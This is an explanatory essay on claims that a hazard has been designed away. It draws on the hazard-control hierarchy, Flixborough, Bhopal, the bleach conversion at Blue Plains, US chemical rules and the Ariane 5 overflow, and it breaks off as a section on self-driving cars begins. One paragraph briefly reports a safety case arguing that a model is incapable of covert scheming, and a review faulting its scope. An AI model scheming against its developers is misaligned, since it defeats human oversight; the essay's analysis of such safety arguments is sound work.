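# Safety arguments that a hazard has been designed away, and what they leave unaddressed

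## Hazards, safeguards and the claim that a danger cannot arise

Engineers can manage a danger with guards, alarms and training, or they can try to design the system so that the danger never arises. Designers who take the second approach often make an elimination claim, an argument that the harmful scenario is now impossible. Chemical engineers make such claims about plants that no longer store a poisonous gas, car makers about vehicles that should never face a choice of whom to hit, and AI developers about systems that have no connection to the internet or no power to act. The vocabulary for judging these claims comes from safety engineering, where the idea of designing out hazards is decades old.

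A lawn mower's fast, sharp blade can take off a toe. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, used the mower to sort safety measures by how they work. The metal deck over the blade keeps hands and feet away simply by being there. A dead-man switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. The operator can also wear steel-toed shoes. These three measures leave the blade in place, but the owner can eliminate it by cutting the grass with a string trimmer instead. Hendershot also suggests using sheep, but concedes that they bring safety problems of their own.

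The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2010), its general standard for machine designers (ISO 12100), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a machine that seldom hurts anyone can still carry a high risk if the injury would be severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. The 2010 text was still current in the summer of 2026, when the German standards body DIN had a draft of its successor, *Safety of machinery* (2026), open for public comment.

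The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard more broadly, as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. This broader definition better suits software and AI, where harm may come from a network connection or a line of code rather than a sharp or hot object. A hazard, then, is a source or condition that can lead to harm.

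### Why removal ranks first

ISO requires designers to work through safety measures in a fixed order. They start with inherently safe design, changing the machine to remove a hazard or make it less dangerous. If that is impracticable or insufficient, they add guards and protective devices. They then tell the user about any remaining risk through warnings, instructions and training requirements. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives employers a similar ranking with five levels, from elimination at the top to gloves and hard hats at the bottom.

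These rankings distinguish removing the source of harm from adding a barrier, which leaves the source in place and blocks its path to people. ISO's top category, inherently safe design, is broader than source removal because it also includes measures such as slowing a moving part. Only a design without the hazard supports an elimination claim, and the Department of Defense ranks choosing such a design separately, above altering a design to make the accident rarer or milder.

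Removing a hazard comes first mostly because the other measures are less reliable. According to the draft revision in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), measures built into a machine tend to stay effective, while experience shows that even well-designed safeguards fail or are defeated, and that users ignore instructions. The draft notes that a guard may slow production, be awkward to use, or get in the way of a task. An operator under pressure then has a reason to take it off, a problem that does not arise if the hazard itself has been removed. The CDC guidance adds that procedures and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and supervisors, whereas with elimination "no exposure can occur".

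Hendershot, an advocate of inherently safer design, stresses that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Any change to a system can create new hazards or enlarge old ones. Early car air bags injured and sometimes killed small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them seriously. One response was to let owners disarm the bag, which eliminated the hazard from the bag but left occupants less protected in a serious crash. This is an example of risk transfer, which means lowering one risk in a way that raises another or moves the risk to other people.

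AI researchers have begun to borrow the ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) orders measures by what they act on, starting with training data, then the model and the system around it, and finally the wider ecosystem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, argues that the field neglects the design level, where developers could prevent points of hazard from existing. If that is right, AI needs more attempts at elimination and people who can tell real elimination from a barrier that is only described that way.

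### Four meanings of "it cannot happen"

People use the same sentence for four quite different situations.

**The source is gone.** The trimmer has no spinning blade, so no spinning blade can cut anyone. MIL-STD-882E has a separate probability level, "Eliminated", for accidents that cannot occur because the hazard is no longer present. The Department of Defense adds that no amount of doctrine, training, warning or protective equipment can move an accident to that level. This kind of claim becomes false if the source comes back or if something else turns out to do the same damage.

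Some safeguards leave the hazard in place but block its path to people, as a steel deck does over a spinning blade. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes plans for storing Swedish nuclear waste that rely on such barriers: a copper canister, a layer of clay around it, and deep rock around both. The waste remains just as radioactive. The engineers chose several barriers because the canister might fail for a reason missing from the calculations. The claim that the waste "cannot get out" is true as long as the barriers hold, and the designers do not rely on any one of them.

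The claim that an event is very unlikely concerns its frequency, and the source and the path may both be intact. The Department of Defense calls such events "Improbable", generally meaning less than one chance in a million, and classifies them separately from eliminated ones. Its matrix still rates an improbable accident that could kill someone as a medium risk. The probability estimate also needs evidence. An absence of past accidents is poor evidence, and the ISO draft tells designers not to presume from it that the risk is low.

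**The event is outside the scope of the analysis.** People climb bridge arches, dive off bridges, and throw things at the boats below. Bridge designers are traditionally responsible for the structure, not for these events. Drawing a boundary is legitimate and unavoidable. ISO's draft excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, but includes cyber threats that affect safety. The problem arises when the summary omits the boundary. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models was incapable of dangerous scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to the headline claim that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covered only severe harm through scheming, in one particular setting inside the company. The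 paper recommends narrowing the headline or adding arguments that address the other routes to harm.

An event outside the scope may have had no safety work done on it. In ordinary speech, people use the same words for this and for the complete removal of a hazard, and a listener who does not ask which is meant will usually assume the hazard has been removed.

### The argument, step by step

An elimination claim usually forms part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case therefore applies only to a particular use of the system in a particular setting. Safety cases are long established in defence and now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers, as *Clear,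 Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes.

Written out in full, the elimination claim has three premises and a conclusion, and then a further step that people often take without stating it:

1. The harm requires condition C.
2. The design excludes C.
3. The system as built and used matches the design.
4. So the harm cannot arise.
5. So no plan for it is needed.

The inference to step 4 is valid, because if the harm needs C and the real system has no C, the harm does not happen. Any weakness must be in the premises, and the string trimmer shows how each of them can be false. In that example, the harm is a deep cut to the operator's leg and C is a metal blade.

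Premise 1 covers every possible cause of the harm, including those nobody has thought of. It is false here, because the spinning line can pick up a scrap of fence wire and throw it hard enough to cut. Premise 2 covers the whole design, and many trimmers have a small fixed blade on the guard that trims the line to length. Premise 3 also covers the trimmer after it is sold, when the owner may have replaced the line with a metal brush-cutting disc. Each of these is a residual case, a situation in which harm is still possible despite the design. These cases make step 4 false as stated, but they don't make the trimmer a bad idea, and it may well be safer than the mower.

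A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out the usual three kinds: reasons why a claim is false, reasons why a piece of evidence is unreliable, and reasons why true premises would still not guarantee the conclusion. The thrown wire counts against a claim, and a test report on a different model of trimmer would be unreliable evidence. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that reviewers should search an argument for defeaters the way engineers search a critical system for hazards.

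Step 5 has a different problem. Step 4 describes the world, while step 5 is a decision about what to prepare for, and the description settles the decision only if it is certain. Suppose a designer is 99 percent sure that premises 1 to 3 are all true. In the remaining one percent of cases, the argument doesn't apply and gives no information about how likely the harm is. That one percent can easily add more risk than a calculated accident probability of one in a billion. Whether a plan is worth having then depends on how bad the harm would be, how much the plan would help, and what it would cost. A first-aid kit in the shed, for example, is worth buying even if the doubt is very slight. Steps 1 to 4 don't address the severity of the harm or the plan's benefit and cost, so step 5 cannot follow from them.

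*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) counts a safety case as complete once the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Step 5 of its method treats accepted doubts as zero, even though they remain.

Hansson uses the example of the *Titanic*, whose hull was divided into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a modern shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong,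 and an error would be disastrous. It is hard to see how any calculation could accurately correct for the possibility of its own error.

Applied without restraint, this reasoning would require a plan for everything, and removing a hazard would never save anyone any work. ISO's draft notes that inherently safe design is the only stage at which designers can eliminate hazards, "thus avoiding the need for additional risk reduction measures". This seems to support step 5 when a hazard has really been removed, but the shipbuilder has removed nothing. The sea is still there, the hull is a barrier, and "unsinkable" is a low estimate from a model. Step 5 is most reasonable when the source of the hazard is physically absent and anyone can check that it is. It gets weaker as "cannot" shifts towards "the barrier should hold" or "the estimate is low". The stakes also matter, since few people would insist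 on a contingency plan for a hazard that could at worst cause a bruise.

### Good reasons for making the claim

Designers can have practical reasons, as well as overconfidence, for claiming to have eliminated a hazard. At the design stage, removing it may be the simplest and cheapest option, according to the CDC guidance, and it leaves no guard to inspect or annual training to repeat. Once a plant exists, the order of costs reverses. Trevor Kletz, the chemical engineer who first set out the idea of inherently safer design in 1978, observed in NEI Magazine that some companies then work through the ranking backwards, because writing another instruction costs less than adding equipment, and adding equipment costs less than rebuilding the process. A designer who presses for elimination early is trying to avoid this.

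A team also has limited time, and working on a danger that has truly gone leaves less of it for the dangers that remain. Every added safeguard is also a change that can bring a new hazard, as the air bags did. It makes sense for the owner who has sold the mower to stop worrying about its blade and buy safety glasses for the trimmer.

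## Chemical plants that remove the dangerous substance

Chemical engineers can make the strongest claims to have eliminated a hazard, because the hazard in their plants is often a substance, and a substance that isn't on the site can't escape from it. This approach took its modern form after an explosion at Flixborough, in the east of England, on 1 June 1974. The plant made a raw material for nylon by passing air through hot liquid cyclohexane, a flammable solvent, in a row of six reactors. When one reactor cracked, workers took it out and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. The pipe gave way, a cloud of cyclohexane vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 28 people.

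Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, mainly blame the poorly engineered bypass pipe. They also say the release would have done much less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its normal boiling point, or put the control room further away. The plant kept the cyclohexane under pressure above that boiling point, so a leak would rapidly form a large vapour cloud. The stock was large because each pass through the reactors converted only a few percent of the cyclohexane, and the rest was recycled.

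Trevor Kletz, then at the chemical company ICI, argued in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" that companies should eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). At Flixborough, a smaller stock would have limited the damage from any large leak, including unforeseen ones, whereas a better bypass pipe would have prevented only one accident.

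### Four strategies

Engineers now sort inherently safer designs into four strategies. The simplest is to use less of the dangerous substance. Manufacturers once made nitroglycerine, an explosive that a knock can set off, in batches of about a tonne. Later plants made it continuously in a reactor holding about a kilogram. Smaller stocks also need smaller equipment, which can save money.

A plant can also substitute a less dangerous substance. Many oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride to make a component of petrol. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes hydrogen fluoride as lethal at 30 parts per million and notes that some refineries have successfully used alternatives such as sulfuric acid or solid catalysts.

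If a plant has to keep the substance, it can hold it under milder conditions. At Flixborough, this would have meant keeping the cyclohexane below its boiling point. AIChE gives Alfred Nobel's dynamite as an early example of inherently safer design. Nobel soaked nitroglycerine into an inert material, which made it much safer to handle.

The last strategy is to simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. If a vessel is strong enough to hold the highest pressure its contents can produce, it may not need a relief valve, or a flare to burn off whatever the valve lets out.

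Many of these changes reduce a hazard without removing it. A kilogram of nitroglycerine can still kill someone standing next to it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) warns that it may not be possible to make a refinery or chemical plant "inherently safe", although engineers can often make it safer. Kletz's slogan supports a claim that the hazard has been eliminated only when none of the substance is left, or so little that releasing all of it would do no serious harm.

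### The tank at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Methyl isocyanate is very poisonous, boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the gas drifted over the city while people slept. It killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands.

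The plant, which belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, had several barriers against such a release. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold and slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber should have neutralised the escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby and was too small for a release of that size. A flare should have burned off the gas, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe. The water sprays could not reach the height at which the gas was escaping.

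Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made in one step and used up in a later one. Storing it was convenient because one part of the plant could run while the other stood idle. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, only the small amount in the pipes and reactors could have leaked. Manufacturers could also make the same pesticide without producing methyl isocyanate, by combining the raw materials in a different order.

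People still dispute how the water got into the tank. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blame workers washing out nearby pipes. Designers who rely on barriers need to settle such questions, because a safeguard against careless washing may not stop a saboteur. Without the tank, neither sabotage nor washing could have caused a release on that scale.

A claim to have eliminated the hazard would still have covered only methyl isocyanate. Both ways of making the pesticide use phosgene, a poison gas that armies used in the First World War. A plant with no stock of methyl isocyanate could have ruled out the 1984 disaster, but its neighbours would still have needed protection from phosgene and an emergency plan in case that protection failed.

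### From chlorine to bleach at Blue Plains

Blue Plains, the wastewater plant for Washington, D.C., replaced its dangerous chemicals. It had used chlorine to kill germs and sulfur dioxide to remove leftover chlorine before the water reached the river. Hawkins, testifying to Congress as head of the city's water utility, said in *Preventing Chemical Terrorism* that six 90-ton railcars of these chemicals stood four miles from the Capitol on 11 September 2001. Within 60 days, the railcars were gone and staff had a temporary system running on liquid bleach and sodium bisulfite. They finished the permanent system in October 2003.

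The conversion cost $16.4 million, and annual chemical costs rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. In return, employees needed less training and had fewer accidents. Hawkins estimated that the change had removed the threat of harmful exposure for 1.7 million people living near the plant, and told Congress, "There is no longer any risk to the public since the conversion."

Part of this claim is as strong as an elimination claim can be. If Blue Plains no longer receives chlorine by rail, a railcar of it can't burst at the plant or on the way there through downtown Washington. A visitor can check for deliveries by looking at the siding. The claim also holds against a terrorist, who might defeat a valve or a fence but can't release chlorine that isn't there. As an example of the danger, Hawkins pointed to a 2005 train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, where escaping chlorine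 killed nine people and injured at least 529.

But "no longer any risk" goes further than that, because bleach gives off chlorine when it mixes with acid. The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *MGPI Processing Case Study* describes how this happened at a factory in Atchison, Kansas, in October 2016. During a routine delivery, sulfuric acid mixed with the factory's bleach, and a cloud containing chlorine spread into the surrounding community. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Releases New Safety Video* (2018) lists more than 140 reported injuries and about 11,000 people who evacuated or sheltered indoors.

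Atchison was not a water plant, and Blue Plains may never receive sulfuric acid. But Blue Plains adopted sodium bisulfite along with bleach, and the two react vigorously, so staff have to keep them apart. A chlorine cloud can form without a tank of chlorine, so a plant that has switched to bleach still needs a plan for a delivery pumped into the wrong tank. Separate, clearly marked filling points would help, but they are barriers that somebody has to maintain.

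### Who bears the risk that moves

A substitution can also transfer risk to other people. The Washington Aqueduct, which supplies the city's drinking water, planned the same change from chlorine to bleach for 2010. In *Decision Rationale for Approval of Washington Aqueduct Treatment Changes*, written for the EPA, Perey (2009) set out the expected side effects. The water would contain slightly more sodium, about 5 to 6 milligrams per litre. Bleach can also contain or form unwanted chemicals such as chlorate, perchlorate and bromate, so the Aqueduct would ventilate and cool its bleach stores better to slow the decay.

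Disinfection might also become slightly weaker. The Aqueduct assumed that bleach could make the water a little more alkaline, which makes chlorine less effective against the parasite *Giardia*. Disinfection is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means a tenth as many parasites survive. At one treatment plant, the lowest monthly average would fall from 6.6 points to 6.0. About four times as many parasites would survive, but still only a thousandth as many as at the required minimum of 3 points.

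In effect, the Aqueduct exchanged a small chance of a disaster near its chlorine tanks for a very slight change in all its customers' water. Some of them, such as those in Arlington and Falls Church, Virginia, may never have lived within reach of a chlorine leak. The EPA approved the change and called the conversion to bleach a safety improvement. It is hard to disagree, because the risk transferred to customers was small and the Aqueduct could measure it and keep it within limits.

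Some of the original hazard may move to a supplier. Manufacturers usually make bleach from chlorine, so their workers and neighbours still face the danger from it. Similarly, the owners of the Flixborough plant rebuilt it to start from phenol instead of cyclohexane, which removed the old hazard from the site. Kletz pointed out that somebody else had to make the phenol, usually by a process about as dangerous as the one that had exploded.

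Smaller stocks can move risk onto the roads. Suppose a plant uses 200 tonnes of a poisonous liquid a year and refills its tank whenever it runs out. It needs four deliveries a year with a 50-tonne tank and twenty with a 10-tonne tank. The smaller tank cuts the worst possible spill at the plant by four-fifths, but drivers make five times as many journeys and connect the hose five times as often. They and the people along the route bear the added risk, though each load is smaller. Whether total risk falls depends on the route, the tanker and the care taken in unloading, so it can't be judged from a safety case that covers only the plant.

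### The US dispute over safer alternatives

The EPA's Risk Management Program covers US sites that hold more than a set quantity of listed dangerous substances. The agency first required some of them to analyse safer alternatives in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019, and brought back a stronger version in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, oil refiners and chemical manufacturers with the program's most strictly regulated processes must consider safer technology. The rule also requires 662 of these sites to assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and to adopt at least one protective measure. These sites are within a mile of another such site, are refineries using hydrogen fluoride, or have had a recent accident. They don't have to remove the dangerous substance, since a measure such as a blast wall can satisfy the rule.

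In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cancel these duties for existing plants. Designers of new high-hazard processes in any industry would still have to consider safer alternatives, but would not have to adopt them. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond advised companies in *RMP Rulemaking Redux* that the 2024 rule's deadline of 10 May 2027 stands until the EPA finalises a replacement. On 24 September 2026 the environmental law group Earthjustice still described the rollback as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

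Cost is the EPA's main reason for the change. Adopting the measures would cost about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected sites cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60 percent of accident costs to pay for themselves, or 75 percent once the cost of the required studies is included. The agency knows of no evidence that they would prevent even half.

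The EPA acknowledges that this calculation leaves out some kinds of damage. It also relies on ten years of accidents, but a rule about removing poisonous gases is partly meant to prevent disasters that happen much less often than once a decade. The same problem affects the agency's argument about hydrogen fluoride. Six of the 43 refineries using it accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs, and the EPA tentatively concludes that most of the others are managing the risk effectively. They may be, but the Bhopal plant had also operated for years without a disaster on the scale of the one in 1984.

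The two sides also read the accident record differently. The EPA counted 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, and infers that many plants already had good prevention programs. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reported that releases causing injury or death had risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Both can be true, because the EPA's total also includes accidents that hurt nobody. Neither trend shows whether requiring safer alternatives works. New Jersey already has such a requirement, but the relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year, too few for the EPA to draw a meaningful conclusion in 2022.

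Industry groups argue that these analyses are much more useful for new plants, since altering existing equipment can be prohibitively expensive. The EPA has found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a single hydrogen fluoride unit. It also warns that a change can transfer risk in ways the analysis misses, and concludes that owners are best placed to decide. Risk transfer is a better reason to compare the alternatives carefully than to drop the duty to compare them.

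Hawkins also opposed a federal mandate, even after the success at Blue Plains. In a 2009 survey of wastewater utilities, 66 percent of respondents had already stopped using chlorine gas, and Hawkins thought local managers should weigh the costs and conditions themselves. But Blue Plains had been slow to switch to bleach, which a study commissioned by the city had recommended in 1991, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plants Fail to Cut Hazards as Concerns of Terrorism Grow*. The switch was in the plant's ten-year spending plan before September 2001, but the railcars were still there that month.

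## The Ariane 5 rocket and the overflow that was ruled out

The engineers behind Europe's Ariane 5 rocket ruled out the possibility that a number would become too big for the space their software gave it, a hazard much harder to see than a railcar of chlorine. On the rocket's first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, the number became too big about 30 seconds after lift-off, and roughly two seconds later the rocket was breaking up. Nobody was on board, but scientists lost experiments that had taken years to prepare. Estimates of the loss range from about $370 million to $500 million.

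The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board had the flight data and both of the rocket's guidance units, which searchers had recovered near the launch pad. In its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the board considered the chain of technical events established beyond reasonable doubt. Engineers have argued ever since about what kind of mistake caused the failure.

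### How a number can be too big

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 different patterns. If half of them stand for negative numbers, a 16-bit integer can range from −32,768 to 32,767. A 64-bit floating-point number can represent far larger values because it works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the scale. A program can safely convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer as long as the value is within the integer's range. A value of 40,000 is too large to fit, so the conversion overflows.

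After an overflow, some processors continue with a wrong number. The processor in Ariane's guidance unit instead raised an exception, a signal that interrupts the program when an instruction fails. A programmer can prevent the exception by checking the value first and, for example, replacing one that is too large with the largest number that fits. Each check takes a little processor time.

The number that overflowed came from the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch, the system has to align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, assuming that the rocket is standing still. One of the results, called the horizontal bias, indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal speed that the sensors detect.

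After lift-off, the alignment software's results are meaningless because it treats the rocket's motion as sensor error. The software still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature kept from earlier Ariane rockets. That feature let controllers halt a countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, so they could still use a short launch window. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its designers kept it so that the two rockets' systems would stay alike.

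### Seven variables and four checks

The designers wanted the guidance unit's computer to use no more than 80 percent of its capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. They analysed each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because further reasoning indicated that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was an elimination claim, which held that the program needed no check because the rocket could not produce the out-of-range value that an overflow requires. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to it.

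Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, said in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the company writing the software had included a guard against this kind of overflow but removed it to reduce the load on the processor.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defend the decision not to check for the overflow. They argue that engineering involves compromises and that a program that checked for every impossible event would never do anything useful. The designers were also right about Ariane 4, whose path over the first 40 seconds keeps the horizontal bias within the 16-bit range with an adequate margin. No Ariane 4 flight with this type of unit had failed in this way.

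The reasoning behind the decision was weaker than its success on Ariane 4 suggests. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The claim that it could not overflow was true of Ariane 4, but nobody had established why. If an engineer had written "this holds because Ariane 4 gains horizontal speed slowly", the next team would have known which change to watch for.

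### A faster rocket

Ariane 5 accelerates hard at first and follows a different path, so it gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the horizontal bias rises in proportion, any margin smaller than fivefold disappears.

Someone with both flight paths and the 16-bit limit could have predicted the overflow on paper. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls this a "very strange decision" and notes that the board gave no reason for it. The unit's specification also listed no limits on its use. The board found no justification in the code itself for the three missing checks, and the project had so much other documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the assumption behind them.

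The software's good record on Ariane 4 also discouraged a second look, since the designers apparently thought it unwise to change something that worked well. Leveson accepts that this policy is sensible, because changes often introduce errors, but argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. That may be too strong as a general rule, but it is right about this overflow, because no number of Ariane 4 flights could show what happens at speeds that Ariane 4 does not reach in its first 40 seconds.

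Testing could still have caught the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with the countdown and flight path of Ariane 5. It could have run that test by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. Another team ran many simulations of complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified by the supplier's tests, but the specification for those tests did not include a flight path. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

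### Why the backup failed too

The overflow occurred in a useless calculation, and if the unit had dropped the alignment result and kept reporting the rocket's motion, the flight would probably have continued. But the specification required the unit to respond to any exception by signalling a fault, recording it and shutting down its processor. The unit could not restart in flight because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

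The Ariane programme tended to plan only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit is a reasonable response to those, since the main computer can switch to a backup. Suppose each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at random during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But Ariane's two units had identical hardware and software, and both measured the same motion. A flight path that caused an overflow in one would cause it in the other, so the backup gave no protection against overflow. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, points out that the same is true of any number of identical units.

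The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode, and the alignment software has 50 seconds left to run |
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias overflows in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 37 to 39 | The main computer swings the engine nozzles to their extreme positions |
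| 39 | The rocket starts to break up, which triggers its self-destruct system |
| 47 | The alignment software would have stopped |

The backup had already failed, so the main computer could not switch to it. The active unit was sending diagnostic information, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then turned the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled it apart.

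The shutdown rule depended on a second claim that a hazard had been eliminated, though nobody seems to have written it down. This claim was that software does not go wrong in flight, so any exception must come from faulty hardware. The board says the designers treated software as correct until someone showed that it was at fault. It recommends instead assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct. The overflow destroyed the rocket only because both claims were false. The conversion had no check because of the first claim, and the shutdown rule, which relied on the second, turned a harmless error into the loss of two healthy units.

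Le Lann considers a backup of a different design mandatory unless engineers can prove that the original design contains no faults. Leveson is more doubtful, citing experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. On Ariane 5, a second team working from the same specification would also have lacked the flight path, and could easily have chosen 16 bits.

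### What the agencies changed

The board made 14 recommendations. The most direct was to switch off the alignment software at lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed in flight. The board also recommended that no sensor stop sending its best available data, that specifications and tests include the Ariane 5 trajectory, and that engineers run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. Reviewers were to look for unstated assumptions about the values of variables and check them against the limits of the equipment. The board wanted outside reviewers to take part and to judge the substance of an argument, not just confirm that somebody had done the checks.

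ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) promised action on all of these points. Switching off the alignment software removes the hazard at its source, because a calculation that isn't running can't overflow. ESA also stopped units from shutting down automatically when they detected a fault. This was a barrier against other software errors, including ones nobody had thought of. If ESA had fixed only the horizontal bias overflow, the next unexpected exception would have been just as dangerous.

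Furniss reported in the aviation press that the new measures could cost up to $320 million. The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997. Its first-stage engine shut down slightly early, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*, but ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) concluded that the launcher had performed well overall.

### The dispute over the cause

The board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Jézéquel and Meyer call it a "reuse specification error" instead. They advocate design by contract, a method in which programmers write into each piece of software the conditions that its inputs must meet. The conversion routine would have included a line limiting the horizontal bias to a certain maximum. They argue that any competent quality team would then have checked that limit against the Ariane 5 flight path, which would probably have prevented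 the accident.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that the written condition Jézéquel and Meyer propose would have prevented the failure. He had worked on flight-control software for fighter aircraft, and he notes that engineers who thought an overflow very unlikely might not have written the condition at all. They might also have got it wrong. The sample condition in Jézéquel and Meyer's article checks a number that is already an integer, but the real failure happened while the computer was converting a floating-point number into an integer, so the check would have come too late. The condition also sets no lower limit, although a large enough negative number would overflow too.

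Garlington's most serious objection is that reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 flight path to compare with a stated limit, and the partners had deliberately left that path out of the specification. Garlington has more faith in an integrated test, which would have exposed the fault even with the same code and reviews. Still, the board thought that a declared limit would have helped to reveal the mismatch. Garlington's objection is a reason to supply the flight path as well, and the board asked for both.

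Le Lann disputes that this was a software error. Programmers can't be expected to know how fast a rocket moves sideways, which is a matter of physics, unless the engineers responsible for the whole rocket tell them. If the designers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, the rocket would have crashed in the same way and the board would have blamed the hardware. In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann adds that the next two flights succeeded with the alignment software switched off after lift-off. Their success therefore did not depend on correcting the code that had overflowed.

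Even the common description of the accident as a case of reused software may be wrong. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises a paper by O'Halloran, who reported that engineers had rewritten the software when they replaced mechanical gyroscopes with laser ones. They seem to have reused the old requirements rather than the old code. The board's best guess was that the calculation that overflowed had made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes, in which case Ariane 4 no longer needed it either. O'Halloran also thought the engineers might not have been able to tell at that stage that Ariane 5 would not need the quick realignment. A review confined to reused code could have missed the problem, because the assumption had survived a complete rewrite.

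Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, finds some truth in all the usual diagnoses but adds a failure of risk management. Nuseibeh argues that leaving the variable unprotected was correct when the designers made the decision but became wrong when the requirements changed. "Correct" is a little generous, since nobody had worked out how large the horizontal bias could get in flight. But Nuseibeh is right that the decision needed another review for the new rocket. The partners had an obvious chance to do this when they discussed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which they agreed to leave out.

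## Self-driving cars that are meant never to choose whom to hit

Makers of self-driving cars are very familiar with the scenario they exclude, because philosophers and reporters have been asking about it for years, whereas nobody on the Ariane project examined the flight path that would destroy the rocket. In the scenario, a car about to hit five pedestrians can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill one person who was in no danger. The makers usually reply that a well-designed car will not get into that position.

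The scenario comes from the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do this. Most also think it would be wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, although this too would kill one person to save five. For philosophers, the problem is to explain why the two cases differ. In the debate about cars, "trolley problem" usually just means a crash in which somebody will get hurt whatever the car does, and the car's action determines who.

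### A mistake made seconds earlier

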